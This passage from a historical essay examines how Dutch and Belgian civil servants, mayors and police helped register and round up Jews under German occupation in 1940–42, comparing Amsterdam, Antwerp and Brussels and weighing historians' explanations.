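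Open protest within the public service began only at this point. Students at Delft went on strike for their Jewish professors. On 26 November Cleveringa gave a lecture at Leiden in honour of his dismissed colleague Eduard Meijers. He said that the Germans' act was beneath them and that Meijers would, God willing, return. Students and others copied the text, and thousands read it within days. The Germans arrested Cleveringa on 27 November, held him for eight months and closed both universities.

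Earlier protests did little to help an official who had to decide whether to sign. In October about half of the country's professors, or somewhat fewer, signed a petition to Seyss-Inquart against discrimination. Most Protestant churches had a protest read from the pulpit on Sunday 27 October, a day after the forms were due. In *Bijna te laat!* ("Almost too late!"), a pamphlet that circulated in tens of thousands of copies, the theologian Jan Koopmans complained that the churches had never told believers whether to sign. He wrote that those who had signed without thinking were now to some extent complicit, and he predicted that the Jews would lose their posts and then their lives. Few others foresaw this in the autumn of 1940, though Koopmans relied only on what everyone could see.

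### Registration and the identity card

The registration of January 1941 extended the same question about grandparents to the whole population. Anyone "wholly or partly of Jewish blood" had to hand in a form at the town hall and pay a one-guilder fee. Officials who processed the forms had answered a similar question about themselves three months earlier. Bakker found no recorded protest against the registration.

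The Netherlands was unusually well equipped to register Jews. Since 1939 every inhabitant had had a standard personal card in a municipal population register, and Amsterdam alone had some 800,000 cards. Clerks could check each registration form against the card, mark the card with a J and clip a small tab to it so that it was easy to find in a full drawer. The roughly 1,050 municipalities then sent the forms to the State Inspectorate of Population Registers in The Hague, where staff under its head, Jacob Lentz, sorted and counted them and drew up lists for the Germans. By 27 August 1941 the inspectorate had received 160,790 forms.

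Bakker has traced how clerks handled individual forms. Hans, a twelve-year-old German orphan, lived in a Jewish boys' home in Amsterdam. The home's staff had typed "unknown" for his membership of the Jewish community and for the number of his Jewish grandparents. Someone at the town hall crossed out both answers with a thick black pencil and recorded him as a member with four Jewish grandparents. In February 1943 the Germans deported him to Sobibor, an extermination camp in occupied Poland, with about a hundred boys from the home. On the form of a five-year-old boy named Izaäk, a clerk changed two Jewish grandparents to four. Such changes mattered greatly because the Germans deported people they classed as full Jews and generally spared half-Jews. The clerks may well have been correcting the forms accurately from the register, but Bakker stresses that they checked when they could have let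 a doubtful answer stand. The government destroyed most of the forms after the war, so no one can tell how common such corrections were.

Lentz's inspectorate was also responsible for the identity card that the Germans wanted everyone aged fifteen or over to have, and it kept copies of all the cards in The Hague. Officials stamped a J on the cards of some 140,000 people whom the Germans classed as full Jews so, as in Belgium, Jews now risked discovery at any routine check. Visser refused to accept a card with a J.

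A German official told Lentz that his office's work was a model for Europe. Lentz wrote back that he and his staff were very pleased, and quoted the inspectorate's motto, "Population accounting is service". Bakker's book dates this letter to October 1942 in the text but to October 1941 in a footnote. If the later date is right, Lentz wrote it when the deportations were in full swing, knowing that the Germans were using his records to send people away. The deportations certainly did not deter his office. In March 1944, when hardly any Jews remained for the Germans to deport, it reprimanded Amsterdam for sending in nineteen registration forms without a date of dispatch.

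The clearest evidence of the clerks' attitude comes from February 1941, when they were still registering Jews. After the first German raids on Jews in Amsterdam, a strike spread through the city. On 25 February, 39 per cent of the municipal workmen joined it, but only 7 per cent of the officials did. In the city secretariat, which ran the population register, only one employee went on strike, a temporary worker, and work on the registration forms continued without a break. The workmen lived under the same occupation and ran much the same risk, so fear alone can hardly explain the gap.

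The secretaries-general were by now also dealing with other people's objections. In March 1941 Christian children's homes complained about a German order to report mentally disabled Jewish children. The acting head of the justice ministry had already tried and failed to have Lentz's office leave this information out of the registers. His colleagues concluded that they could do nothing. The national child protection league had also complained, and they noted that if it still received a subsidy, they could use that to put some pressure on it.

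### From the registers to the front door

During 1941 Visser also warned the secretaries-general repeatedly that the Germans were killing large numbers of the Dutch Jews they had sent to Mauthausen, and he asked for their help. The secretaries-general discussed his information, and one of them eventually raised it with the Germans. In February 1942 Visser learned that he would be sent to a concentration camp if he approached Frederiks again about plans to move Jews to Amsterdam and Westerbork. He died of natural causes three days later.

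The next month Frederiks did write to Seyss-Inquart, after Rauter had told him to stay out of the matter. EHRI's *Concept letter by the Dutch Secretary-general of the Interior to Reichskommissar* is a translation of his draft, which he first submitted to a senior German official for advice. Frederiks argued that Jews were Dutch citizens with equal rights and that the Hague Regulations obliged the occupier to respect Dutch law unless absolutely necessary. He left out Article 46, which was the stronger legal basis. In any case, he had already given up his strongest means of pressure by writing, near the start, that he would have to obey the order.

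That spring the mayors supplied up-to-date address lists of the Jews in their municipalities. Jews had to wear the star from 3 May 1942, and from 30 June they had to be at home between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to TracesOfWar's *Anti-Jewish measures in the Netherlands since 1940*. The first call-ups for "work in the East" went out on 5 July, and the first train left Westerbork for Auschwitz ten days later.

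### The Amsterdam police

At first the Germans relied on these written call-ups, but fewer people obeyed them over time. In mid-August Wilhelm Zöpf, who ran the Sipo-SD's department for Jewish affairs in the Netherlands, ordered its Amsterdam branch and the Zentralstelle, the German office that organised the deportations from the city, to use their own personnel to fetch Jews from their homes. But the Amsterdam Police Battalion, under the city's chief of police, Sybren Tulp, was the first to carry out the order, on the night of 1 September, according to Yad Vashem's *Transport from Westerbork, Camp, The Netherlands to Auschwitz Birkenau, Extermination Camp, Poland*.

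In Amsterdam, the Zentralstelle sent lists of addresses to the police stations, and policemen went to those addresses in the evening, when the curfew obliged Jews to be at home. Other people had already established who was Jewish and decided who should go, so the constables did not have to do either. The lists came from the files of the Jewish Council, a body of Jewish leaders that the Germans had set up in 1941 to pass on their orders. The municipal registers mattered less as a direct source for these arrests than as the basis for deciding who counted as a Jew and whose identity card carried a J, which could expose anyone who tried to slip away.

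Earlier decrees had also turned the persecution into ordinary police work, because each ban created an offence for the police to deal with. In June 1942, before the deportations began, Tulp had founded a Jewish Affairs Office within his force because he thought Amsterdam policemen knew the city better than the Germans did and could track Jews more effectively, according to Anne Frank House's *Establishment of the Jewish Affairs Office*. The office dealt with Jews who went without a star, used public transport or kept a bicycle or radio, and with people who hid Jews, according to Oorlogsbronnen's *Collection of the Bureau Joodsche Zaken*. Its head was an NSB member and an antisemite, and his men beat and robbed the people they arrested. Regular policemen also took part in the evening arrests.

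The pressure on regular officers came mostly from inside the force. Tulp was eager for the work, and in September, at his request, Rauter asked for 10,000 litres of petrol a month for the Amsterdam police because of the roundups. An officer who objected went against his superiors and, as Bakker notes, most of his colleagues, who felt that no one should shirk his duty. Some of the likeliest objectors had already gone. Between the autumn of 1941 and the autumn of 1942, the authorities forced out 350 to 400 policemen across the country whom they considered anti-German. Of the 2,400 policemen in Amsterdam, Bakker names one, an inspector, who openly refused an order to fetch Jews in August 1942, and he lost his job.

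This kept most of the men taking part for a few weeks, but they grew more reluctant and the Germans began to look for more willing helpers. On 2 and 3 October 1942 the Germans still used the entire Amsterdam police force in the largest raid until then, according to Joods Monument's *Raids in 1942*. A week later a single train took at least 1,703 people from Westerbork to Auschwitz.

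## What did Belgium's top officials mean by the lesser evil?

In the summer of 1940, Belgium's secretaries-general adopted a policy known as the lesser evil. Its central idea was that officials should stay in office and make concessions, because direct German rule would be worse. That October, the German military administration offered them the option of having no part in the coming anti-Jewish measures, and they turned it down because of this policy.

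### The case for staying

In the summer of 1940 this was a strong argument. The Belgian army had surrendered on 28 May, more than 200,000 soldiers were going to prison camps in Germany, and about two million people, including many officials, had fled their homes. As Schram describes, the secretaries-general had to feed the population, restore transport, deal with the refugees and fight unemployment and inflation. All the Belgian authorities agreed that restarting the economy came first, which suited the Germans.

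Belgians also remembered the first occupation, when the Germans had taken machinery and deported workers to Germany. Business leaders wanted to prevent this from happening again. Led by Alexandre Galopin, the governor of the Société Générale, the country's largest holding company, they decided that factories should reopen and supply Germany in exchange for food imports. *La Belgique docile* (Van Doorslaer, Debruyne and colleagues, 2007), the report of an official inquiry, finds that this "Galopin doctrine" fitted perfectly with the secretaries-general's policy.

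Belgian officials had equally bad political memories of the First World War, when the Germans set up a Flemish puppet government and divided the country's administration, as Müller describes in *Learning from Failure*. In 1940 the Germans could have tried this again with the VNV, a Flemish nationalist party that supported Nazi Germany. Its French-speaking counterpart, Rex, also wanted government posts. The Belgian authorities had learned from the first occupation to keep as much of the administration as possible in their own hands.

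Some of their other reasons were less public-spirited. According to Van Doorslaer and colleagues, much of the political and administrative elite had lost faith in parliamentary democracy and would have liked an authoritarian government under the king, a Belgian version of Vichy. Many also expected Germany to win, or at least to keep Belgium in its sphere of influence after a compromise peace. In November 1940 Paul Veldekens, who headed the bar at the Court of Cassation, tried hard to prevent a protest against the exclusion of Jewish lawyers, arguing that it could harm Belgium just when its fate might be decided, perhaps within two weeks. When Jules Coelst, later acting mayor of Brussels, was asked why the city's mayors had not protested against the register of Jews, he replied that at the end of 1940 they had been less certain of a British victory.

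### The choice of October 1940

On 10 October 1940 Harry von Craushaar, Reeder's deputy, told Jean Vossen, the secretary-general of the interior, that anti-Jewish measures were coming. According to Van Goethem, von Craushaar offered three options. The secretaries-general could issue the rules themselves. If they would not, the Germans would issue them and Vossen would have them carried out. If the Belgians refused to do either, the Germans would issue the rules and carry them out themselves. The next day Vossen told his colleagues that the military administration was very reluctant to take the third option, but von Craushaar had still offered it.

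They chose the second option that day. Vossen wrote to von Craushaar that for constitutional reasons they could not take responsibility for the measures, citing the article that made all Belgians equal before the law. Maxime Steinberg, the first major historian of the persecution in Belgium, read this letter as a real refusal. The legal scholar David Fraser disagrees, because Vossen also wrote that the Hague Regulations gave the occupier the right to legislate on the subject. Van Goethem sides with Fraser, and the rest of the letter supports them, since Vossen objected to putting Belgian names on the rules but gave the Germans a legal argument for issuing them.

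This position became known as passive execution. Belgian officials would not issue anti-Jewish rules, but they would apply those the Germans issued. The first two German ordinances, dated 28 October, were published on 5 November.

The memory of the judges' strike of 1918 was a poor reason to reject the third option, because under von Craushaar's offer the secretaries-general would have given up one task and kept their posts. They may have feared that a refusal would damage relations with the Germans on everything else, or give them a reason to bring in the VNV. But Vossen had already refused the Germans without such consequences, both over the firearms searches in Charleroi and over guarding the railways. When the mayors of greater Brussels offered police and gendarmes in June 1940 to protect the railways against sabotage, Vossen would not let any gendarme take part, and von Craushaar eventually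 accepted this.

### The hangman and the condemned man

The secretaries-general wanted legal backing for their choice, so in November they consulted the Council of Legislation, an advisory body of leading judges and jurists. On 16 November Jean Servais, a retired chief prosecutor, sent them a separate opinion. He wrote that people participated in a measure if they helped draft it or carry it out, but not if they were merely subjected to it. He compared this to an execution, in which the hangman carries out the sentence and the condemned man takes no part, even if he places his head on the block of his own accord. Schram attributes this comparison to the Council's magistrates, but Van Goethem traces it to Servais's opinion.

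The Council's advice followed on 21 November, signed by its secretary, Raoul Hayoit de Termicourt. The Council held that the ordinances violated equality before the law, freedom of worship and the independence of the courts, and that any official who participated in them would break his oath to the constitution. But it then narrowed the meaning of participation to exclude anyone who did what the occupier forced him to do, because he was only undergoing the measure.

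As examples, the Council listed the ways in which Jews themselves would have to comply, and it included two municipal tasks in the same list. Town halls could keep the register if they relied on declarations that Jews made "spontaneously", and they could put up notices on Jewish businesses if the owners asked. Officials could not make inquiries or take any further steps to make the ordinances fully effective.

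This is how the Council allowed officials to keep a register that it had just found unconstitutional. By its reasoning, when a Jew came to the counter and asked to be registered, the clerk was only responding to a request. But Jews came because the ordinance threatened them, and not the clerk, with fines, prison and the loss of their property. Van Goethem points out that without its references to Jews, the passage claims that the town halls were acting under compulsion, which was plainly untrue.

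Servais's comparison does not excuse the clerk either. By Servais's definition, anyone who helps carry out a measure participates in it, and a register of Jews could hardly exist without someone to keep it. The condemned man in the comparison is the Jew who registers, and the clerk is much closer to the hangman. Van Goethem adds that Belgian officials, unlike a hangman, had no legal duty to apply these ordinances.

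Officials also argued that registering Jews was humane because it saved them from punishment. In November 1940 that was true for any Jew who wanted to obey the ordinance and needed somewhere to register. But if the secretaries-general had refused, the Germans would have had to provide the offices and clerks themselves.

### From the register to the red stamp

Officials soon went beyond passive execution. On 6 December 1940 the secretary-general Henri Adam sent a circular with instructions for compiling the register and making the notices for businesses. He extended the registration deadline from 30 November to 20 December and asked for a report by Christmas Day on how well the work had been done. Only two weeks earlier, the Council had forbidden extra steps to make the ordinances effective. Town halls also had many practical problems to solve, and Van Goethem finds that officials in Antwerp,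 Brussels and Liège worked very actively to solve them.

The ordinance also required each person's identity card to note the registration, a requirement the Council's advice did not discuss. Clerks stamped the cards in French and Dutch to record that the holder "has requested his enrolment in the Register of Jews". Anyone could consult the register without showing identification.

Once Reeder had the registers copied for the German services, the officials who had agreed to keep them no longer controlled the records. The Council's advice had not covered this. The historian Lieven Saerens cites a count by Steinberg that the Sipo-SD eventually had index cards on 55,670 Jews in Belgium, including children. Besides the town hall registers, the Sipo-SD had information from the Association of Jews in Belgium, a compulsory body that the Germans had set up. In March 1942 the Association had to carry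 out another registration and copy each form for the German police. These forms were sorted by street and house number.

In the spring of 1941 Romsée, a VNV member, replaced Vossen and took charge of the gendarmerie and the supervision of provinces and municipalities. One of the top officials' main reasons for staying in office had been to keep such men out, and within a year they had failed to do so in one of the most important ministries. Defenders of the policy could still say that the VNV would have taken more posts if everyone had resigned.

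On 29 July 1941, Romsée ordered "Jood-Juif" to be stamped on identity cards. He issued the order himself, as a Belgian circular, at the Germans' request, so officials could no longer claim passive execution. The secretaries-general had rejected this course, the first of von Craushaar's three options, in October 1940. Municipal clerks were used to applying the ministry's instructions on Jews, and they applied this one too.

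Romsée was not the only secretary-general to take such steps. In October 1940 Marcel Nyns, at the education ministry, quickly agreed to a German request for a commission to check schoolbooks. A year later a secretary-general's circular banned textbooks written or published by Jews.

### What the concessions achieved

By the spring of 1942 the Belgian authorities had conceded a great deal. Besides the register and the dismissals, they had helped set up separate Jewish schools. In the winter of 1940–41 provincial governors and municipalities had helped the Germans expel foreigners from the Antwerp district to Limburg province. Almost all of the 8,609 expulsion orders were for Jews.

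Van Doorslaer and colleagues conclude that the Galopin doctrine brought Belgium neither the food imports nor the protection for workers that its supporters had hoped for. In October 1942 the Germans introduced forced labour in Germany for Belgians.

There were some smaller benefits. The Germans had set up a trust company under Belgian law to manage seized Jewish property. Schram finds that this law prevented them from disposing of the property as they wished, but they could still control it, and they liquidated most Jewish businesses. The Germans also promised not to deport Jews with Belgian nationality, and kept this promise until September 1943. That gave fewer than 4,000 people an extra year, when some may have found somewhere to hide. The promise didn't cover Jews who were foreign or stateless, who made up at least nine in ten of the Jews in Belgium.

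Whether the policy was a lesser evil therefore depends on whose interests are counted. Non-Jewish Belgians could plausibly expect some benefit from a working administration, while most of the harm from the anti-Jewish concessions fell on people who had no say in the policy. Van Goethem suggests that officials could regard the Jews as a lost cause without being antisemites, because they expected the Germans to drive the Jews out of the country no matter who drew up the register.

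The officials had the least to lose by refusing in October 1940, when the Germans had offered to take over the work. A refusal might not have prevented a register of Jews, since a German office did its own census of Jewish businesses that autumn and had recorded 7,729 by December. But registering tens of thousands of people in their home towns, and keeping their addresses up to date, would have been a much larger job for a German administration that was short of staff. The register would probably have been later and less complete.

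By 1942 a refusal had less effect, because the Germans could turn to other Belgian offices. In May they ordered forced labour for Jews, and the secretaries-general refused to cooperate. The one responsible for labour resigned. But the National Labour Office, created a year earlier and run by Fritz-Jan Hendriks of the VNV, organised the work without them. In three months it sent 2,252 Jewish men in nine convoys to build coastal fortifications in northern France.

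Refusal could still work where the Germans had no substitute ready. In the summer and autumn of 1942, Belgian notaries would not handle the sale of buildings belonging to "absent" Jews. The Antwerp prosecutor supported them in October, citing the Hague Regulations' ban on confiscating private property. The Germans had to appoint a German notary, and by then few people wanted to buy. Germany's military prospects had worsened since 1940, which made it easier to refuse, but the notaries were using a legal argument that the Council of Legislation could have used two years earlier. The secretaries-general did not clearly invoke this ban on behalf of Jews until after September 1943, when the Germans began deporting Belgian citizens and nine of them died on the way to the Malines camp.

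### The official inquiry

In early 2003 the Belgian Senate asked CegeSoma, a state research centre on the world wars, to investigate whether the Belgian authorities had shared responsibility for the persecution of the Jews. A special law gave its historians access to official and private records. They began work in September 2004 under Rudi Van Doorslaer and in February 2007 presented a report of more than 1,100 pages, *La Belgique docile* ("Docile Belgium").

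Van Doorslaer concluded that the Belgian state had been docile and, in several crucial areas, had cooperated with the persecution to a degree unworthy of a democracy. He treated the November 1940 decision to carry out the registration as the first turning point, and the participation of Antwerp's police in the 1942 roundups as part of the second. *In de spiegel van politieverslagen* (Van Goethem, 2009) also links the police's participation to the secretaries-general's agreement of autumn 1940. Van Doorslaer attributed the state's conduct to poor legal preparation for a second occupation, weak support for democracy, and hostility to foreigners among the elite, sometimes mixed with antisemitism. He thought the secretaries-general had deliberately chosen to cooperate because nearly all the Jews were foreigners.

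When the historians on the inquiry's advisory committee discussed a draft of this conclusion in November 2006, most thought it gave too little weight to circumstances compared with political ideas, especially in explaining why Brussels and Antwerp behaved differently in 1942. The authors promised to take this into account. In his own work, Van Goethem, a committee member, stresses the expectation of a German victory, which he considers strong enough to have swayed even people sympathetic to Jews.

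The record of 1940 supports both explanations. The belief that Germany had won helps explain why officials also gave way on illegal measures unrelated to Jews, such as the forced retirement of officials over 60. The inquiry's emphasis on nationality better explains why the Brussels judiciary and university protested against the dismissal of Belgian Jews but not against the register, which mostly listed foreigners.

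The inquiry's evidence was also uneven, because Antwerp's police and court records had largely survived but many of those in Brussels and Wallonia had not. Charleroi's central police records, for example, had been burned in the late 1970s. CegeSoma's page about the book *La Belgique docile* mentions numerous political reactions in 2007 and 2008. In 2011 the historian Anne Roekens published a shorter version for teaching.

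## Why did Antwerp's police join the roundups when Brussels refused?

Antwerp and Brussels were under the same military administration and the same secretaries-general, and both cities registered their Jews in December 1940 under the policy of passive execution. But according to Saerens (2003), in *Inleiding*, the Germans deported 65 per cent or more of the Jews in Antwerp, compared with 37 per cent in Brussels, 35 per cent in Liège and 38 per cent in Charleroi. When the Germans asked for police help in seizing Jewish families in the summer of 1942, Antwerp's police helped and the Brussels police refused.

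### The Antwerp roundups

On the morning of 15 August 1942 the Sipo-SD asked Antwerp's police headquarters, probably by telephone, to provide men for that evening. Around noon the chief of police, Jozef De Potter, ordered the police stations to have three deputy commissioners and 50 constables ready. He did not say what the men would do, and he may not have known, but he stressed that the stations had to supply them. The constables blocked the streets while Germans went into the houses and arrested about 1,000 people, including women, children and the elderly.

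Some of the policemen then wrote reports, which went to the public prosecutor, Édouard Baers, and the mayor, Leon Delwaide. One wrote that he didn't know how many people, including women and children, the Germans had taken, or why. This was odd in a police report, since an arrest is supposed to follow an offence, and Van Goethem takes it as a possible sign of unease. Neither Baers nor Delwaide responded. On 19 August De Potter forbade political discussions on duty, so some of his men were probably arguing about what they had seen.

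On 27 August De Potter called for 64 men. This time he wrote "deportation of Jews" in the margin of the order and underlined the word "must" twice. Erich Holm, who ran the Sipo-SD's Jewish section in Antwerp, also had 40 SS men and 50 German military policemen. By his own account, Holm discovered half an hour after starting that Belgian policemen had warned Jews with hastily written leaflets, in return for gifts, and that many had gone into hiding. He called off the roundup. Van Goethem shows from the stations' logbooks that headquarters cancelled the Belgian policemen's duty soon after six, contrary to Saerens's earlier account that they took part in arrests that day. The Malines camp also recorded no arrivals from arrests on that date.

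Majerus (2003), in *Logiques administratives et persécution anti-juive*, considers this leak more extraordinary than the police's part in the other roundups, because policemen so rarely disobey orders. But if Holm was right about the gifts, at least some of the men did not act out of sympathy alone.

Holm was furious. At five o'clock the next day he told four deputy commissioners that, as a punishment, the police would have to arrest 1,000 Jews by themselves. Anyone who disobeyed would go to Breendonk, a German prison camp south of the city. The deputies contacted De Potter and then passed on the order. Overnight the police arrested at least 1,135 people, more than Holm had demanded. They followed an instruction to spare Belgian citizens and nationals of Germany's allies, but Saerens describes them dragging others out of their homes, including the sick and injured.

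The threat of Breendonk can explain what the police did that night, but not their part in the next roundup, before which no one had threatened them. That roundup began on the morning of 11 September, lasted more than 24 hours and led to 1,422 arrests. German lorries drove around the city picking up people wearing the star, while Antwerp policemen fetched others from their homes, transported them and made arrests in the street. After the war De Potter said he had protested to Rudolf Leiber, who headed the police section of the local military administration. According to De Potter, Leiber replied that the Germans and the Belgian ministries were still discussing whether Belgian police could do this work. De Potter's men kept doing it in the meantime.

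Antwerp's police also helped with smaller arrests. In late September the Germans began waiting for Jews at the offices that distributed ration stamps. On 24 September a policeman in the district of Deurne detained a 33-year-old Dutch Jewish woman who had come for her ration stamps, and a colleague went to fetch her two children. When representatives of the Association of Jews complained to Delwaide, he said at first that he could do nothing. On 30 September Reeder told the Sipo-SD that it could no longer, on its own authority, order Belgian police to arrest Jews. The police seem to have stopped taking part in these arrests in October, when Flemish SS men took over the hunt for Jews.

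### How Antwerp read the letter of July 1941

Antwerp's police had grounds to refuse all of this. In his letter of 24 July 1941, von Falkenhausen upheld the broad reading but promised that German police would make any arrests about which Belgian policemen had scruples. The arrests of August 1942 fitted that exception as well as almost any could have.

De Potter interpreted the promise so narrowly that it did not cover the roundups. He later told Baers that he distinguished between arresting someone and following an order to fetch someone and hold him for the Germans. He accepted scruples about arrests but thought that his men always had to carry out orders to fetch people, and he treated the seizure of Jews as fetching. Delwaide maintained that arrests concerned only the judicial police, who investigated offences under the prosecutor, and were therefore not a mayor's responsibility. But the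 administrative police, whom the mayor directed, were responsible for supervising foreigners, and Delwaide had received the reports on the roundups. Van Goethem asks what reason either man had to narrow a concession that the Germans had made.

Both men gave these explanations in November 1942, when they had to defend themselves, and they may have worked them out after the event. But the explanations fit how Antwerp's police had worked since the start of the occupation. In June 1940 Armand De Schepper, then the prosecutor, had agreed with the local German authorities that the police would act as auxiliaries of German justice. A telephone call from the Germans was enough to send a constable to someone's door, and the police did not distinguish between the military administration and the Sipo-SD.

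The first arrests of Jews followed the same routine. In December 1940 the police delivered the orders expelling Jews to Limburg, and when 17 people on the Germans' list failed to appear at the station, the Germans asked for their arrest. Gustaaf Zwaenepoel, then acting chief of police, consulted Delwaide, who provided an old army bed store as a lock-up. The documents called the prisoners "foreigners" or "expelled persons" and never Jews. Zwaenepoel also told De Schepper about the arrests, and De Schepper raised no objection but put nothing in writing. Zwaenepoel recorded the conversation, and two years later De Potter cited it as his authority.

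Saerens sees the roundups as an extension of what Antwerp's police had already been doing. In June 1942 they handed out call-ups for Jewish forced labour in northern France and escorted the men to the train. Later they fetched people from home without using force. On 15 August they sealed off streets, and two weeks later they were breaking up families on their own.

### The Brussels mayors

Greater Brussels had 19 municipalities, each with its own mayor and police. Since 1874 their mayors had met in a joint conference, which had no formal powers but allowed them to give the Germans a single answer. Jules Coelst, acting mayor of the city of Brussels, chaired it in 1942.

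In 1940 the conference had been no braver than Antwerp. All the Brussels municipalities registered their Jews, and the city dismissed 22 Jewish employees. City officials even designed the registration card that the interior ministry sent to the rest of the country as a model. Georges Pêtre, the mayor of the small municipality of Saint-Josse, objected that the ministry's circular was unconstitutional, and on 13 December the conference complained in a letter that it had never approved the card. Saerens thinks the letter shows some reserve about registration. Van Goethem thinks the mayors were only correcting an embarrassing mistake, which seems more likely, since registration began three days later.

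Brussels first diverged from Antwerp over arrests in general. On 7 July 1941, the city's prosecutor, Lucien Van Beirs, wrote to the police that the occupier had no power under Belgian law to order an arrest, and that an official who carried out such an order without being forced to was guilty of unlawful arrest. Van Beirs adopted this narrow reading of the Hague Regulations more than a year before his colleague in Antwerp did. Von Falkenhausen contradicted him in his letter two weeks later, but the Brussels police chief continued to refuse.

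The Brussels mayors' attitude hardened in early June 1942. On 3 June the Germans asked how many yellow stars the municipalities would need, and Coelst had the police work out the number, which came to 29,912. But two days later the mayors' conference refused to distribute the stars because it considered the measure a direct attack on the dignity of every human being. Coelst suggested that Jews might hand out the stars themselves, and eventually the German command and the Association of Jews distributed them. In Antwerp, municipal staff distributed about 15,000 stars without protest.

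On the night before the conference's refusal, 60 Brussels policemen had turned out for what the Germans called a "general patrol". They found themselves guiding and interpreting for German military policemen who were taking hostages, mostly former Belgian officers and non-commissioned officers. Coelst sent the Germans an angry letter. Jean Herinckx, the mayor of Uccle and the conference's legal expert, forbade his police to help in any German operation except to keep public order. On 2 July the conference agreed to a text by Herinckx refusing all German requests for arrests.

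Majerus found that the Germans twice asked the Brussels police to arrest Jews. Steinberg and Saerens had both believed that the Germans did not dare to do so after the refusal over the stars. The military administration made the first request on 3 July 1942, the day after the mayors had agreed on their policy. It concerned Jews who had ignored call-ups for work. Coelst replied that the municipal police existed only to maintain order, and that he would have to answer to a criminal court for an arbitrary arrest. He did not mention the injustice to Jews, or the stars.

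The Germans then told the provincial governor, Albert Houtart, to instruct Coelst, but Houtart supported Coelst instead. He argued that these arrests fell under the exceptions in von Falkenhausen's letter, the same letter that De Potter thought obliged him to act. Even Romsée, the VNV man at the interior ministry, asked von Falkenhausen to leave the arrest of Jews who refused work to German police. He wrote on 29 August, just after Antwerp's police had spent the night arresting more than a thousand people.

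On 3 September, Alfred Thomas of the Sipo-SD made the second request, for 100 to 150 policemen to accompany German units that evening and guard the people they arrested. A senior Brussels policeman told him that the mayor had allowed no such help since the affair of the hostages. Thomas answered that only foreigners were involved this time and that the Germans would make the arrests themselves. Coelst still refused, and the Germans carried out the roundup with their own men.

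Not every Brussels constable kept to the refusal. In July one had guided two Sipo-SD officers to the home of a Jew, and the police of Saint-Gilles handed over a man who had torn the German seals off his own door. During the September roundup the Germans kept two constables inside the cordon for about two hours, perhaps to control traffic or calm bystanders. These were isolated cases, whereas in Antwerp the whole force took part on its chief's orders.

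### Baers and the meeting of November 1942

Baers had become Antwerp's prosecutor in February 1942 with the support of the VNV and the German military administration. His office collected the police reports on the August roundups in a file labelled "arrests of Jews" and took no action on them.

Baers changed his mind after 6 October 1942, when the Germans introduced forced labour in Germany for Belgians and local policemen began to ask whether they had to arrest those who refused. The war was also turning against Germany in North Africa. Saerens wonders whether Baers was influenced by his elder sister Maria, a Catholic senator who had brought him up. On 12 November she protested to the Germans against sending women to Germany. Four days later Baers asked De Potter to explain why his men had arrested Belgians who were due to leave for work in Germany, and added that any arrest not provided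 for in Belgian law was a crime.

De Potter was alarmed and replied with a long account of two years of arrests for the Germans, including arrests of Jews. He wrote in the margin that it concerned "duty done". He asked whether the police should really observe only Belgian criminal law, and Baers said yes.

On 23 November, Baers, De Potter and Delwaide's secretary met three officials of the military administration. Baers told them that the police could no longer help with anything that led to someone losing their liberty. After almost two hours of discussion, the Germans fully accepted his position, giving up the police help on which the August and September roundups had relied.

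The agreement protected Belgians from arrest by their own police, but it came too late for the Jews of Antwerp, and Baers had not acted on their behalf. The next day he called the police's conduct "magnificent". De Potter, who had a reputation as a resister after the war, answered that he had only submitted to Baers's authority. Delwaide wrote to Baers that he had not known about the arrests of 28 August and would have opposed them, because Belgian police clearly could not act in such cases. He had said nothing of the kind after 15 August, or before 11 September. The Germans dismissed Baers in February 1943, and he later ran a resistance organisation in the province that helped men avoid forced labour.

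### Explaining the difference

Steinberg and Saerens explain the difference mainly by ideology, above all antisemitism and hostility to foreigners. Saerens found that by the late 1930s Antwerp's Catholic press no longer distinguished between foreign and Belgian Jews in its attacks, whereas people in Brussels still did. Jews also got less help in Antwerp, where one Catholic priest in eight helped them to escape, compared with one in two in Brussels.

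But antisemitism does not explain why Antwerp's police also arrested non-Jewish Belgians for the Germans until November 1942. It also does little to explain why the two mayors acted differently, since both had spoken against foreigners before the war and only Coelst had singled out Jews. Saerens accepts that prejudice was only one cause, but he finds it almost unthinkable that the police would have seized more than 2,000 non-Jewish Belgians in the same way, including children, old people and the sick. He is probably right, since Baers did nothing while the police took whole families of foreign Jews but acted within weeks when the Germans wanted Belgian workers.

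Van Goethem gives more weight to legal habit and to sympathy for the New Order, the authoritarian Europe that Germany promised to build. The habit is well documented, and constables may have seen the roundups as a continuation of it. After the liberation, some Antwerp policemen reported colleagues for hitting or insulting Jews during the roundups, apparently without realising that their own part in the arrests was a problem.

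Most of the evidence of sympathy concerns Delwaide. In the autumn of 1940 he helped plan an adult education programme that included lectures on the Hitler Youth and a course on racial science. He also prepared Antwerp's merger with eight neighbouring municipalities, which the Germans wanted. The merger brought five men from the VNV and Rex into the city's executive in January 1942. It also put the Jews of the suburbs under De Potter's police. When a councillor objected in April 1941 to an illegal forced retirement, Delwaide answered that they had to adapt to the situation.

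Such sympathies were not enough to make a city's police join the roundups. Charleroi had a Rexist mayor in the summer of 1942, yet Saerens found no sign that its police helped with roundups. Ghent's mayor was a leading member of the VNV, and its police refused to arrest Jews, citing the Hague Convention and the Belgian constitution. De Potter, who gave the orders in Antwerp, had no known political views.

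Majerus instead points to how each police force was used to dealing with German requests. He thinks Coelst's refusal had little to do with sympathy for Jews and came from a longer dispute over arrests of any kind. The police of Schaerbeek, another Brussels municipality, later cited Coelst's letter about Jews when they refused to arrest workers who had contracts with German firms. Brussels refused to arrest either group, while Antwerp complied in both cases. The best explanation for the difference in August and September is that each force continued what it had already been doing.

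To explain why Brussels refused, Van Goethem points to the capital's elite, which turned against the Germans from the summer of 1941. Saerens adds that from January 1942 the Brussels mayors knew the Germans were planning to merge their municipalities too. They expected to lose their posts, so they had less reason to be careful. That may have made them bolder in June and July 1942, but Van Beirs had taken his position six months before the mayors learned of the plan.

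It is also unclear how much Delwaide decided. Saerens thinks De Potter must have consulted Delwaide before the roundups, just as the Brussels police consulted Coelst. Van Goethem believes De Potter could have acted alone on 15 August, because his men routinely carried out such requests. If he did, the police handled the roundup as routine work, and the mayor had no chance to consider it before the people were taken away.

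The conduct of the police explains only part of the gap in deportation rates. The Germans staged four roundups in Antwerp, counting the one that Holm called off, but only one each in Brussels, Liège and Charleroi. Those three cities had almost the same deportation rate, even though the Liège police had stood guard at a deportation in August. The Germans also struck in Antwerp first, in August, when people had less warning. Van Goethem suggests that they may have wanted to clear Antwerp of Jews because it was a leading city in Flanders, which they considered Germanic, though he has no document to prove it. Antwerp's Jews also lived closer together, which made them easier to find.

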